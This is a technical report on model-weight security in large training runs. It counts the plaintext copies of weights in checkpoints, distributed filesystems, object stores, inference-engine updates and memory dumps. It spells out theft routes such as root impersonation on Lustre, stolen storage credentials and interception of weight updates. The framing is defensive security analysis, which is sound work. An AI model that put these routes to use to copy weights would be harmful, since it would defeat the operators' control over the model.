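Someone who can alter a stored checkpoint might get code to run inside the training process, which has the plaintext weights in memory. This is a serious weakness because it can turn permission to change a file into permission to read the weights. Encryption may not prevent this unless the software also checks that nobody has changed the file.

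Safetensors, a format from the AI company Hugging Face, removes this danger because its files have no place for instructions that the reading program would run. Each file consists of a short header, which lists the name, type, shape and position of each tensor, followed by the numbers. A flaw in the program that reads the header could still cause harm, and an altered file could still contain the wrong weights.

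| 18 GiB checkpoint | Write | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | 27.1 s | 14.4 s |
| Safetensors | 34.9 s | 8.1 s |

Andersen and colleagues took these measurements on a three-billion-weight model. They recommend using pickle during training, because it writes large checkpoints faster, and converting to safetensors for later use. That makes sense for speed, but it means a run automatically reloads files in the risky format after every crash. With asynchronous saving, most of the extra writing happens in the background, so safetensors seems worth the slower writes here.

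Changing the format of the weights doesn't remove pickle from the rest of the checkpoint. PyTorch's standard writer also pickles the metadata file, which every process reads at the start of a load, and the library uses PyTorch's general loading function for non-tensor data. PyTorch has a restricted loading mode that accepts only approved types of object, but an example in the documentation turns it off for non-tensor data. The step counter, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the training data are simple values that a plain text format could store.

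### A worked case: FlashNext-RL

*FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes one job's checkpoints in unusual detail. The job used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts its weights according to the results. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 125 billion weights and a fixed lookup table of another 51 billion numbers. One node with eight accelerators did the training, and three more nodes ran the model to produce the attempts.

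The training state didn't fit in the node's accelerators, so the software kept the main weights, gradients and optimizer state in host memory, about 1.4 tebibytes in all, and copied parts to the accelerators as needed. This node's host memory therefore held the complete weights in plaintext even when no save was in progress.

The job produced two kinds of checkpoint. The full checkpoint, used to resume training, was 923 GB, a little under the 8 bytes per weight that the Muon optimizer needs. The job wrote it to the node's own drive in about 70 seconds, and the team accepted that they would lose it if the node had to be replaced. The other was an export of the weights in 16-bit format, about 225 GB, used to evaluate and run the model.

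Saving the full checkpoint at first created a second copy of almost everything in it. Yao and He had placed each process's tensors side by side in one large block of pinned memory to speed up transfers. PyTorch's writer clones any tensor that occupies only part of a larger block, since the file might otherwise include the rest of the block. It therefore cloned every tensor and kept the clones until each file was complete, which took up about 940 GiB across the node. Presenting each tensor as its own block at the same address fixed this, because the writer could then use the original.

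Each piece of software worked sensibly on its own, and the extra copy arose only from the combination. The team had a strong reason to find it, because the node didn't have enough free memory to hold it. On a host with more memory, the job could have run normally with a second plaintext copy that nobody knew about. Reading the configuration won't reveal how many copies exist, so an operator who wants to know has to measure memory during a save, as Yao and He did.

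Loading had a similar problem. The library saved the lookup table once, but all eight processes read all of it when training resumed, which took up to 760 GiB of memory. The table never changes, so the team left it out of the checkpoint.

The export went through three versions. The first gathered all the 16-bit weights in one process's host memory, which took another 225 GiB. The second gathered and wrote one layer at a time, which kept memory use low but paused training for 236 seconds. The third copied layers from the updated weights that the training node already sends to the accelerators on the other three nodes after every training step, using four reusable buffers of about 4.9 GiB each. It still had to gather 29 of the 49 layer files again, but the pause fell to 32 seconds, and the files were complete 133 seconds after the write began. In all three versions, the entire model passed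 through a single process, so an attacker inside that process wouldn't have to collect shards from anywhere else.

The transfer to the other nodes carried about 260 GB and took about 19 seconds. A training step averaged 22 minutes, and the job saved a full checkpoint every 15 steps, or roughly every five and a half hours. The weights left the training node 15 times for each full checkpoint, so strict control over checkpoint files would cover only a small part of the weight traffic in this kind of training.

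## What can a distributed filesystem or object store see?

Storage servers usually receive checkpoints in plaintext, so they can read whatever they hold. The share of the model each server holds depends on how the system divides files among servers and disks. An intruder on a node can also request the files from the servers, and whether that works depends on how the servers verify the requester's identity.

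### How Lustre stores a checkpoint

Many of the largest supercomputers use Lustre, a distributed filesystem. According to the Lustre manual, many sites use a single Lustre filesystem for dozens of clusters. The Apertus team trained its model using a shared Lustre filesystem, and Coles and colleagues traced much of the early variation in training speed to other users' jobs.

A client module in each node's kernel makes the filesystem look like an ordinary directory. When the training program opens a checkpoint file, the module contacts a metadata server, which keeps the file's name, owner, permissions and layout. The layout lists the objects that hold the file's contents and their locations. The module then reads or writes the contents directly on the storage servers. The metadata server normally doesn't handle the contents, but it records every checkpoint's name, size and age.

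Lustre can stripe a file, cutting it into pieces and writing them in turn to several storage targets. A target is a volume, usually an array of disks, attached to a storage server. With four targets and the default piece size of 1 MB, the first target gets pieces 1, 5, 9 and so on, or a quarter of the file. By default, however, Lustre uses only one target per file, so each file is stored whole on a single target unless someone changes the setting. If each training process writes its own file, each shard is then complete on one target. PyTorch's metadata file, which lists the name and shape of every tensor, is also stored whole on a single target.

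*IO for Large Language Models and secured AI workflows* (Degremont and Dauchy, 2024) describes a Lustre system at NVIDIA with 96 targets in 12 storage appliances. A checkpoint of a 340-billion-weight model took up 4.3 TiB, or about 14 bytes per weight. If Lustre spread it evenly, each target would hold about 49 GB and each appliance about 394 GB, so an attacker working from the storage side would need to break into all 12 appliances to get the whole checkpoint. In tests, a single client node moved data at 91 GiB per second. At that rate, one node with permission to read the checkpoint could fetch all of it in about 48 seconds.

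### Tectonic, 3FS and object stores

Meta's Tectonic runs its client library in the application instead of the kernel. *Facebook's Tectonic Filesystem* (Pan, Stavrinos and colleagues, 2021) explains that this library divides a file into blocks, turns each block into chunks and writes the chunks directly to storage nodes. Separate metadata services record which files are in a directory, which blocks make up a file and which disks hold a block. A storage node handles only chunks, with no record of the files they belong to. Someone who broke into one would find readable fragments of many files but would need the metadata to put them in order.

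Where the client software runs affects which code must be trusted. A flaw in Lustre's kernel module could give an attacker control of the whole node. A flaw in Tectonic's library would expose the process that uses it. That is equally serious if the process is training a model, but less so if it is a monitoring tool reading a file.

DeepSeek built its own filesystem, 3FS. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), the company's paper on its cluster, describes 180 storage nodes with 16 solid-state drives each. A metadata service keeps file names, sizes and locations in a key-value database, and every client can access every storage service. *Fire-Flyer File System*, the project's introduction, reports a test in which more than 500 client nodes together read about 6.6 TiB per second. Each client had a 200-gigabit link, fast enough to read the 810 GB of Llama 3's 16-bit weights in about half a minute.

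Guo and Tomlinson list an object store's two operations as PUT (save) and GET (fetch). In services such as Amazon's S3, the client normally sends these requests over an encrypted connection to a front-end server, which decrypts them and passes the data to the storage machines. The front-end servers handle complete objects in plaintext, or at least complete parts of a large upload, whereas a Lustre or Tectonic storage server receives only the pieces it will store.

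### Replication and erasure coding

Lustre normally keeps one copy of a file's contents and relies on the disk array under each target to survive a failed drive. 3FS stores complete copies of each chunk on different nodes. A write passes along a chain of copies, and the chunks stay readable when any one node is down (Yang and Li, 2025, *DeepSeek-AI Fire-Flyer File System (3FS)*). The blogger accelazh (2025) describes chains of three copies, but DeepSeek's paper says that its cluster mirrors data, which means two copies. The capacity is consistent with two, since Lockwood puts the drives' total at 44 petabytes and the paper gives usable space of just over 20 PiB.

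Tectonic can store copies too, but for large, long-lived files it typically uses RS(9,6), a Reed–Solomon erasure code. The client library splits a block into nine equal data chunks and computes six parity chunks, each a different weighted sum of the nine. Any nine of the 15 chunks give nine independent equations in nine unknowns, so the software can recover the block after losing any six. The client sends reservation requests to 19 storage nodes, writes to the first 15 that accept and treats the write as complete once 14 have succeeded. A background service later rebuilds any missing chunk.

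| Method | Disks per block | Space for a 4.86 TB checkpoint | Disk losses it survives | Share of the block on one disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 2 | 9.7 TB | 1 | All |
| Three copies | 3 | 14.6 TB | 2 | All |
| RS(3,3) | 6 | 9.7 TB | 3 | A third |
| RS(10,4) | 14 | 6.8 TB | 4 | A tenth |
| RS(9,6) | 15 | 8.1 TB | 6 | A ninth |

Erasure coding doesn't keep a file secret, because the data chunks are plain slices of the file and the formula for the parity chunks is public. But it spreads the chunks across machines, so a thief who takes one machine gets less of the file. Pan and colleagues describe a production cluster of 4,208 storage nodes with 36 disks each. A 4.86 TB checkpoint spread evenly over that cluster would take up about 1.9 GB per node, including parity, or 53 MB per disk. DeepSeek's 180 nodes, storing two copies of the checkpoint, would each hold about 54 GB, or 3.4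 GB per drive.

None of these fragments would let a thief run the model. A state service would look for something that can read all of them, such as an administrator's account, the software update that every storage node installs, or the repair service. To rebuild a lost RS(9,6) chunk, a repair service must read nine others, which together contain the complete block. It therefore needs access to chunks across the cluster, even though it doesn't handle users' file requests.

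### How the servers decide who is asking

On Linux, every user has a number and every file records its owner's number. Root, the administrator account, is number 0 and can start programs under any other number. The kernel enforces these rules well enough on one computer, but on a network, the servers depend on what the client's kernel sends them. Baidu Cloud's *Set Different User Permissions for Different Directories* (2025) explains that NFS, an older protocol for sharing files, checks user and group numbers instead of names. Degremont and Dauchy write that Lustre by default trusts any client that mounts the filesystem, along with the numbers it sends.

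An attacker with root on one ordinary node can thus claim to be the user who owns the checkpoints, and the servers will send them. This works from any node that can mount the filesystem, even one outside the training run, such as a login node or a machine in another team's cluster.

The table shows what such an attacker could read if the operator used only one of the available protections.

| Protection | What root on one node can still read |
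|---|---|
| None | Every user's files |
| Root squash | Every ordinary user's files |
| Kerberos | Files of users whose tickets are on the node |
| Node map with a subdirectory mount | Everything in the directories that the node may mount |
| Object-store credentials | Whatever the credentials on the node allow |

Root squash makes the servers treat root (user ID 0) as an unprivileged user, but root can still switch to another user's ID first. The Lustre manual acknowledges that root squash doesn't stop users from accessing other users' files. In the large cloud companies' managed Lustre services, customers have to turn it on. Google Cloud's *IP-based access control* says that it is off by default and that the best protection is not to let users become root at all. AWS's *Lustre root squash* describes an optional list of clients that keep full root access, and an attacker would naturally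 look for one of those clients.

#### Kerberos

Kerberos requires the client to prove the user's identity instead of just claiming it. A central service issues tickets, which are encrypted credentials that expire, and the metadata server checks the user's ticket. Root can't forge a ticket for a user who has never logged in to the node, but it can take tickets that are already there, and a training node must have one for the user who runs the job. Kerberos therefore protects checkpoints from the rest of the cluster much better than from the training nodes.

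It also adds components that must be trusted. An attacker who controls the central service can issue a ticket in anyone's name. NVIDIA's setup includes another service, Sybil, that fetches users' tickets for automated test jobs. Each node normally has its own secret key. Administrators can save work by installing one shared key on many nodes, but the manual warns that compromising one of those nodes would then make all of them insecure.

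On NVIDIA's system, the storage servers authenticate the node, and only the metadata server checks the user. A node with altered client software might therefore be able to bypass the metadata server and request objects directly from a storage server. A change planned for Lustre 2.17 and later would tag each object with its owner's number, which would let the storage servers check objects too.

Kerberos can also encrypt the traffic. Without encryption, the contents cross the storage network in plaintext, and a compromised switch or network card could copy them. Degremont and Dauchy found that authentication alone had no measurable effect on the speed of large transfers, but that checksums and encryption cut throughput by up to 85% with as many as 64 clients. They concluded that storage servers should use only authentication.

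That conclusion may be too pessimistic for checkpoints. The same team simulated a fully parallel save that took 16 seconds, and an 85% drop in throughput would lengthen it to just under two minutes. That could be acceptable for a run that saves in the background every ten minutes or so, though the encryption would also use processor time on the nodes.

#### Node maps and subdirectory mounts

A node map is a Lustre rule that applies to a group of clients. It can limit them to one subdirectory, which they see as the whole filesystem, and make that subdirectory read-only. Even root can't mount anything outside it. *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef and Buisson, 2025) describes further controls in version 2.17, including a way to block a suspect node without shutting it down.

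The same version can add a fixed offset to every user number from a group of clients. With an offset of 100,000, a program that claims to be user 1,007 appears to the servers as user 101,007. The ranges of different groups can't overlap, so root on one group's node can no longer impersonate a user in another group, though it can still impersonate other users in its own.

Lustre normally assigns a client to a node map by its network address, which an attacker may be able to fake. Buisson (2025), in *Changing nodemap membership paradigms*, gives two safeguards, which are denying users root on the clients and using strong authentication. An attacker who has taken over a node already has root, so only authentication helps in that case. Buisson also describes a newer method that identifies clients by a secret key instead of an address. It is easier to manage, but the servers accept any client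 that has the key, so an attacker who copied it could connect from a different machine.

Lustre can also require clients to report which policy they enforce under SELinux, a Linux system that restricts what programs may do. Each client sends a short description that includes a hash of the policy, and the servers refuse a client whose description doesn't match the expected one. But the client produces the description itself, so an attacker who controls its kernel could presumably send the expected one. This is why attestation relies on a report that the hardware signs.

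#### Credentials in an object store

Object stores ignore Linux user numbers. In S3, the client uses a secret key to sign each request, including the operation, the object's name and the time. The service recomputes the signature and checks whether the key's owner may perform that operation. Being root on a node therefore gives an attacker no rights in the store by itself, but root can usually find the key in a file or in the training program's memory, or obtain one from the cloud's credential service. A stolen key may work from any machine that can reach the store, unless the operator has restricted it to certain networks.

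A job that only copies finished checkpoints to S3, like the one in *K2-Horizon*, can have a key that allows PUT but not GET. An attacker who stole that key couldn't use it to download old checkpoints, but the job still has to read each new checkpoint from the cluster's filesystem.

Tectonic also checks each request. An authorisation service approves the opening of a file and issues a token that names the resource. Every layer, down to the storage nodes, verifies a token for the resource the client requests. Verification takes tens of microseconds, a negligible delay. Tectonic therefore avoids the gap in Lustre's storage servers.

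*Managed Lustre* (Wang, 2026) proposes a scheme between the two approaches. A client presents an identity token when it mounts the filesystem, and an external service validates the token. The servers then restrict the session to one project's files, regardless of what the client's root user claims. They don't sign or encrypt later requests, which keeps transfers fast but leaves the contents in plaintext on the network. The developers expect to include the scheme in Lustre 2.18.

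Secrets also spread through careless installation. 3FS uses access tokens, and a setup guide for Huawei's Kunpeng servers includes a step to create one for the filesystem's root user. Kunpeng's *Creating the Admin User, Storage Targets, and Chain Table* tells the administrator to save this token in a file, and Kunpeng's *Deploying the FUSE Client* tells them to copy that file to the client node. The example token has no expiry date. DeepSeek may well do this differently, but anyone who followed the guide would leave an administrator's credential for the whole filesystem on a machine that needs only part of it.

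### What encryption on drives and servers protects

Many drives encrypt everything they store. The drive unlocks its key when the server starts, then encrypts each write and decrypts each read. Storage servers can do the same in software, with the key in their own memory. S3 has encrypted all new objects by default since 2023, with keys that Amazon manages unless the customer chooses otherwise.

Encrypting drives protects the data on disks that leave the building, as they regularly do in large clusters. If 1% of DeepSeek's 2,880 drives failed each year, that would be about 29 drives, each with room for 14 TiB of fragments that would be readable if unencrypted. An operator can also make an encrypted drive unreadable by erasing its key, which takes seconds and works even when overwriting the whole drive would be impractical.

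Encryption at rest doesn't protect against anyone who uses the system while it is running. A compromised server can read the drives because they decrypt data for it. Authorised clients receive plaintext, and so does an attacker who has taken over a client or stolen its credentials. Some object stores let the customer supply a key with each request, but the server then receives both the key and the data. Readers can therefore infer little about protection from remote attacks when a company states that it encrypts its checkpoints "at rest". To prevent servers from reading a checkpoint, the client must encrypt it before sending it and keep the key from them.

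### Deleted checkpoints that remain

Deleting a file usually removes its name and marks its space as free, without erasing the contents. The Lustre manual warns that when someone moves a plaintext file into an encrypted directory, the original may stay recoverable from free space on the disk. Overwriting a file doesn't reliably erase its contents on solid-state drives, because their controllers write new data to different cells. Tectonic marks objects as deleted, and a background process removes them later. Its storage nodes also keep frequently used chunks in a separate flash cache.

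A snapshot preserves the filesystem's files as they were at one moment, even if they are later deleted. It uses little extra space at first because it shares unchanged data with the live system. But when a run deletes a checkpoint that is in a snapshot, the disks can't reuse that space until someone deletes the snapshot too. If a run keeps only its latest 4.86 TB checkpoint and the storage team takes a snapshot every day for a month, the run's directory shows one checkpoint while the disks hold about 30 others, or 146 TB.

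Snapshots can also make old checkpoints easier to reach. Lustre snapshots are meant to be available on login nodes, so that users can recover lost files without an administrator's help. The snapshot tool requires the management server to be able to log in to every other Lustre server without a password. Anyone who took over the management server could probably use those logins to read all the storage servers, which would undo much of the benefit of spreading the checkpoint across them.

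Object stores can retain deleted data through versioning. When an S3 bucket, the container for a set of objects, has versioning turned on, an ordinary delete request only adds a marker that hides the object, and anyone with permission to read old versions can still fetch it. Operators have good reason to use versioning because it protects a run from an attacker who tries to destroy its checkpoints. An interrupted upload can also leave parts in storage until someone cancels the upload or a clean-up rule removes them.

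Backup systems have their own accounts and deletion schedules. A checkpoint that the training team deletes after an hour can remain in a backup for months, controlled by people who may not know that the backup contains a complete model.

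## How many copies of the weights exist during a run?

A run the size of Llama 3's can easily have more than 200 copies of the weights at once. A copy here means any set of data from which someone could assemble all the weights and run the model, even if the data is split into thousands of pieces. Checkpoints from two days count as two copies because a thief could use either.

Some copies are far more useful to a thief than others. A copy may be complete in a single directory or split into shards across thousands of machines. It may be plaintext, or encrypted with a key kept elsewhere. It may last for seconds or years, and it may include optimizer state, which a thief doesn't need.

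### A count for Llama 3

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) confirms the layout of 16,384 accelerators, with each layer split eight ways, 16 pipeline stages and 128 replicas. Meta also sharded the weights, gradients and optimizer state across the replicas. Between steps, the cluster therefore holds one full-precision copy of the 405 billion weights, with a different small part on each of the 2,048 nodes.

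During a step, the accelerators gather 16-bit weights for the layers they run. Meta kept these weights for the backward pass, whereas ordinary full sharding deletes them and gathers them again. By the end of the forward pass, each replica can therefore have a complete 16-bit copy. That makes up to 128 copies, or about 104 TB. Each node holds about 51 GB, a sixteenth of the model.

The table adds the copies outside accelerator memory. Their numbers are based on an assumed run that keeps 80 checkpoints, exports its 16-bit weights once a week for 54 days, and has one server evaluating an export.

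| Copy | Number | Contents | How long it lasts | Least an attacker must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main weights in accelerator memory | 1 | Weights and optimizer state | The whole run | All 2,048 nodes |
| Gathered 16-bit weights | Up to 128 | Weights | Part of each step | 16 nodes |
| Staging copy in host memory | 1 | Weights and optimizer state | Minutes, or until the next save | All 2,048 nodes |
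| Stored checkpoints | 80 | Weights and optimizer state | Hours to months | One account that can read them |
| Stored exports | 8 | Weights | Months | One account that can read them |
| Evaluation server | 1 | Weights | Hours | 2 nodes |

The total is 219 copies during a step and 91 between steps. On an ordinary cluster, all of them are plaintext to the software that handles them. Encrypted drives protect the stored copies from someone who steals the disks, but not from someone who logs in.

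Most of the copies are the 128 gathered ones, but these are harder to steal than a stored checkpoint because the attacker needs a node from each of the 16 pipeline stages. An attacker who could take over nodes only at random would need just over 50 on average to get one from every stage. A single stolen account might be enough to get any of the 88 copies in storage.

The count also depends on how the storage system adds redundancy. If it keeps three complete copies of every file, the 80 checkpoints become 240 copies. Tectonic's usual erasure code instead adds two thirds more data as parity, which a thief would have to combine with other chunks to recover any weights.

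### How sharding changes the total

The table compares ways of arranging the same model on the same 16,384 accelerators. For arrangements that gather only one layer at a time, the number is the amount of gathered data divided by the size of the model.

| Arrangement | 16-bit copies in accelerator memory | Full-precision copies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing divided among replicas | 128, all the time | 128 |
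| Distributed optimizer | 128, all the time | 1 |
| Llama 3's sharding | Up to 128 during a step | 1 |
| Llama 3's layout, deleting each layer after use | About 16 at a time | 1 |
| Full sharding with no tensor or pipeline split | About 130 at a time | 1 |

Deleting each layer after use would cut the gathered data to about an eighth, because each accelerator runs about eight of the model's 126 layers. Software often fetches the next layer early, which would double that amount. Deletion also gives limited protection, because an attacker who stays on a node for one whole step still sees every layer that the node runs.

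The last row has almost the same number as Llama 3's arrangement but is much less secure, because the entire model passes through every node, so an attacker would need to compromise one node instead of 16.

The number of copies also depends on the number of accelerators. Meta trained on 8,192 of them for part of the run, which gives 64 gathered copies. For a later stage with very long texts, it divided each text among 16 groups of accelerators and had only 8 replicas. Accelerators that work on different parts of one text still need the same weights, so the total stayed at 16 × 8 = 128 copies.

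### How long old checkpoints stay

A run must keep its newest complete checkpoint until the next one is finished, so storage briefly holds at least two. The retention rule determines how many more are kept. The table assumes a save every 13.4 minutes for 54 days and Tectonic's usual erasure code.

| What the run keeps | Checkpoints on day 54 | Size | Size with parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest two | 2 | 9.7 TB | 16 TB |
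| The newest two, one per hour for a day, and one per day since the start | 80 | 389 TB | 648 TB |
| Everything | About 5,800 | 28 PB | 47 PB |

The strictest rule would reduce the run's total from 219 to 141, and keeping everything would raise it to about 5,900. The middle rule covers most reasons for going back to an earlier copy, such as a fault that takes several days to trace.

Disk space alone might not force an operator to choose which checkpoints to keep. Meta's storage for Llama 3 had 240 PB across 7,500 servers, so the full 47 PB of checkpoints would have taken about a fifth of it. The Solar Open team apparently had room for most of its checkpoints as well.

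Larger models may make deletion more attractive. Applied Compute, a company that trains AI agents, puts a full training checkpoint for Moonshot's Kimi K3 at about 28 TB. Eighty of those would need 2.2 PB before any redundancy. An operator short of space could delete the optimizer state from old checkpoints and keep only the 16-bit weights, which would save five sixths of the space. The remaining weights would be enough for evaluation, but a thief would still have just as many copies to target, and each would be quicker to steal.

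A retention rule also has to cover snapshots, backups and old object versions. If it applies only to the run's own directory, the count in the table will be too low.

### Copies for evaluation and research

Each evaluation of a checkpoint loads the weights onto another set of accelerators. ByteDance's jobs did this about 110 times a day, though many of the models were probably small. Serving the 405-billion-weight model takes fewer machines than training it, because a server holds no gradients or optimizer state. Two nodes with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators each are enough.

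Researchers may also copy weights to places where they can work on them freely. Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of an industry task force on SL5, said in the May 2025 talk *Security* that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Thiergart expected AI companies to cut back on this, and they may have done so since. An 810 GB export would fit on a one-terabyte laptop drive, even though the laptop couldn't run the model.

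These copies are harder to count than those in the training job. The job's configuration specifies the number of replicas, but a researcher can make another copy with one command, and whoever manages the run may never hear of it. The only reliable way to limit such copies is probably to control who can read a complete export.

### Inference engines in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can add more copies than evaluation and research combined. The model attempts its tasks on inference engines, programs that run a model to generate text. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that training and generation suit different hardware. Many systems therefore put them on separate clusters with separate copies of the model, and the engines need new weights after each update.

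The reinforcement learning job that Yao and He describe had six engines on three nodes, and each engine held a complete 16-bit copy of the weights. The same nodes ran the sandboxes in which the model executed commands and tested its code, with up to 672 attempts in progress at once. Each attempt had its own Kubernetes container, but a program that broke out of one and took control of the host could probably read the weights. The main training cluster in a pretraining run has no comparable reason to run untrusted code.

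By default, each engine would also have loaded its own copy of the model's 95 GiB lookup table into host memory, so a node with two engines would have held two copies. Yao and He made the engines share one.

#### Broadcasting the whole model

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has published the tool it uses to update the weights in its engines. The tool's documentation, *Checkpoint Engine*, describes an update in three stages. The tool keeps sharded weights in host memory and first copies them to accelerators a few gigabytes at a time. It then broadcasts each portion to all the accelerators that are generating text. Finally, each engine copies only the parts it needs.

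Moonshot reports that updating Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, takes about 20 seconds across thousands of accelerators. In its benchmark, updating one engine took 14 seconds and updating 16 took 16 seconds. Operators therefore have little reason to limit the number of engines for the sake of update speed. If each engine holds one copy of the weights on 16 accelerators, every additional thousand accelerators adds about 62 copies.

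New engines can join while others are working. They load a small metadata file and then copy the weights directly from the host memory of existing engines. This avoids reading the weights from storage again, but controls on stored checkpoints don't cover the transfer. The operator has to control who can obtain the metadata file and connect to those hosts.

A broadcast exposes the whole model to each recipient. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual way to update weights in vLLM, a widely used inference engine. If an engine splits each layer across eight accelerators, each accelerator receives the complete layer, keeps an eighth and discards the rest. An attacker who controlled the process for one accelerator could save every layer as it arrived and have the complete model after a single update.

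#### Sending only the parts each accelerator needs

Hao and colleagues' system sends each inference accelerator only its own slices of the weights. When the engine starts, vLLM's loading software does a trial run with an empty tensor and records how it cuts and rearranges each layer. During an update, the inference process uses that record to request slices, the training process cuts them from the gathered weights, and the data moves directly between their accelerators.

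One test of this method used Kimi K2 in 16-bit form, with 32 training nodes and 16 inference nodes. The inference nodes held four complete copies of the weights, and sending all 7.9 TB took 7.5 seconds. On a smaller model, the method reduced the transfer time from 65 seconds to 3.5.

The faster method is also more secure, at least against an attacker who only watches. But the inference process selects which slices to request, so someone who controlled it could probably request the others too, unless the training side checked each request against what that accelerator should hold. This check seems to require little computation, because the correct slices don't change between updates.

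LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a method that updates weights faster in SGLang, another inference engine, by using more memory. Each training process keeps an extra 32 GB of weights in host memory, already arranged for one of the engine's accelerators. Across 256 training processes, this takes about 8.2 TB, equivalent to eight copies of Kimi K2 in 8-bit form. The update time fell from 53 seconds to 7.2 seconds. For one model with 30 billion weights, however, the new method was slower than a broadcast.

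| System | Size of one copy | Update time | Extra weights held for the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Checkpoint Engine*, 16 engines | About 1 TB | 16 s | One copy in host memory |
| LMSYS, broadcast | About 1 TB | 53 s | Small buffers |
| LMSYS, direct | About 1 TB | 7.2 s | Eight copies' worth in host memory |
| Hao and colleagues, four engines | About 2 TB | 7.5 s | A few layers at a time |
| Yao and He, six engines | 0.26 TB | 18.6 s | Roughly one layer at a time |

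A fast update doesn't require several spare copies of the weights. Hao and colleagues and LMSYS each moved about 8 TB in just over seven seconds, but Hao and colleagues held only a few layers in transit. The times come from different hardware, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

Both direct methods use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's operating system. Monitoring software on the host would probably not capture the contents of such a transfer, so the network equipment or the training software would have to record it.

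Updates can also be frequent. Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) refers to training steps of under five minutes for models of about a trillion weights, with an update after each step. At that rate, the weights leave the training job at least 288 times a day. A person could hardly approve each of these transfers, though they could approve each export of a pretraining checkpoint.

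#### Sending only the changes

Engines may be in another data centre, and bandwidth between data centres is scarcer than within one. Jiang and colleagues found that moving a trillion-weight checkpoint between two Amazon regions through an object store took 87.5 minutes. Their system, NeMo-DCR, sends only the values that have changed.

Few 16-bit weights change at each step because the format is coarse. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. At the learning rate used in the tests, one update moves the more precise main copy of the weight by roughly 0.000001, so only about one weight in 120 (0.8%) crosses to the next 16-bit value. This rough estimate agrees with measurements on six models, where 0.6% to 1.2% of values changed per step.

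To find the changes, the training nodes have to keep the version of the weights they last sent. NeMo-DCR stores it in host memory, spread across the training processes, which adds one complete copy plus about 3% or 4%. The engines apply the changes in place and need no extra copy. In tests where 3% or 5% of values changed, updates were 12 to 40 times faster than sending the full checkpoint through the same object store.

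A thief who intercepted one set of changes couldn't run the model with it. Most changes are masks showing which bits to flip, and a mask is useless without the previous value. But someone who had already stolen one complete version could keep it up to date by intercepting every later set, which would mean capturing only a small fraction of the original traffic. The links between sites are an obvious place to try this, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that training across several data centres exposes internal networks to interception. Encrypting these transfers should add relatively little overhead because they are small.

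### What stays behind in memory and dumps

Deleting weights from memory usually just marks the space as free. PyTorch keeps freed accelerator memory for reuse without erasing it, so parts of the 128 gathered copies can remain between steps until other data overwrites them.

Weights might also remain in accelerator memory when the job ends. Guo and Tomlinson warn that this could happen, though they don't report a measured leak, and add that accelerators and their drivers often lack adequate monitoring. In Llama 3's layout, a single node could leave behind at most a sixteenth of the 16-bit weights plus its small part of the main copy. An evaluation server would be a better target because two nodes could leave behind a complete model.

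#### Page cache and swap

The operating system's page cache can retain a checkpoint after the program that read or wrote it has exited. A host with 1.6 TB of memory, like those used for *K2-Horizon*, has room for an entire 810 GB export. An evaluation node could therefore hold two complete copies, one in its accelerators and one in the cache, and the cached copy could remain after the evaluation ends. An attacker who controls the kernel can read that copy without the file permissions that ordinary users need.

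Common ways of measuring memory can give the wrong number of copies. Yao and He added up the memory that each training process appeared to use and got 2,251 GiB, but the true figure was 1,578 GiB. The total was too high because the eight processes shared the lookup table and each process's figure included all of it. A total for processes can also be too low, since it normally omits cached files that no program is using. An operator has to measure shared memory and the page cache separately.

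Swap is disk space to which the operating system can move memory that programs haven't used recently. Plaintext weights moved there may stay on the disk after a restart. Among staging buffers, only unpinned ones can be swapped out. Many clusters turn swap off for speed, which also avoids this problem, and Kubernetes by default won't start on a node where swap is on. Swap therefore seems a smaller risk than the page cache, and easier to remove.

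#### Crash dumps

When a program crashes, Linux can save the program's memory to a file called a core dump so that engineers can find the cause. In Yao and He's job, each of the eight training processes held 58.9 GiB of main weights in host memory. Dumps from all eight could contain the entire trained part of the model.

If an exchange between accelerators hangs, a timeout in the communication software may stop every participating process, and each might then write a core dump. Meta attributed seven of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions to such timeouts. Whether a dump contains weights depends on the settings, including size limits that may cut it short. In a job like Llama 3's, an ordinary core dump would mostly contain staging buffers, because the rest of the weights are in accelerator memory. NVIDIA's debugging tools can save accelerator memory too, but only if someone turns that on.

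When the operating system crashes, it can dump the host's entire memory to a file. Administrators usually configure these dumps to leave out programs' data, which keeps the files small and excludes most weights. This setting is worth checking because engineers may send the dumps to a hardware or software supplier when they ask for help.

#### Debugging snapshots

Meta saved Llama 3's checkpoints for debugging as well as recovery. Engineers tracing a bad weight may need the actual values, and a copy they set aside for this can remain after the retention rule would have deleted it, especially if it is in a personal directory.

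Much debugging doesn't need the weights. To diagnose hangs and slow communication, Meta used a recorder that stored a description of each exchange between accelerators, along with the point the program had reached. Its engineers could turn on more detailed recording as needed, without changing the code or restarting the job. This detailed mode would be useful to an intruder if it could save tensors, so an operator would want to restrict what it can record.

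## How few copies could a run manage with?

In principle, a run can survive any hardware failure with one plaintext copy of its full training state, the one in its accelerators. Everything it stores elsewhere for recovery can be encrypted. Existing recovery systems keep more plaintext, mostly to restart faster.

### Why one plaintext copy is enough

Training can't continue without the main weights and optimizer state, so the accelerators must hold at least one full working copy, plus 16-bit weights for the layers they are running.

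The run must also survive the loss of a failure domain, which is a set of equipment that can fail together, such as a node, a rack or a site. It needs enough information outside the domain to rebuild whatever was inside. This can take much less space than a second copy. Suppose n nodes share a state of size S, and the run must survive the loss of any f of them. The other n − f nodes must hold at least S between them. If all nodes hold equal amounts, each needs S/(n − f), and the total is nS/(n − f), which exceeds the state itself by

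extra = fS/(n − f).

In groups of eight nodes that can each lose one, the extra is S/7, or about 0.7 TB for Llama 3's 4.86 TB state.

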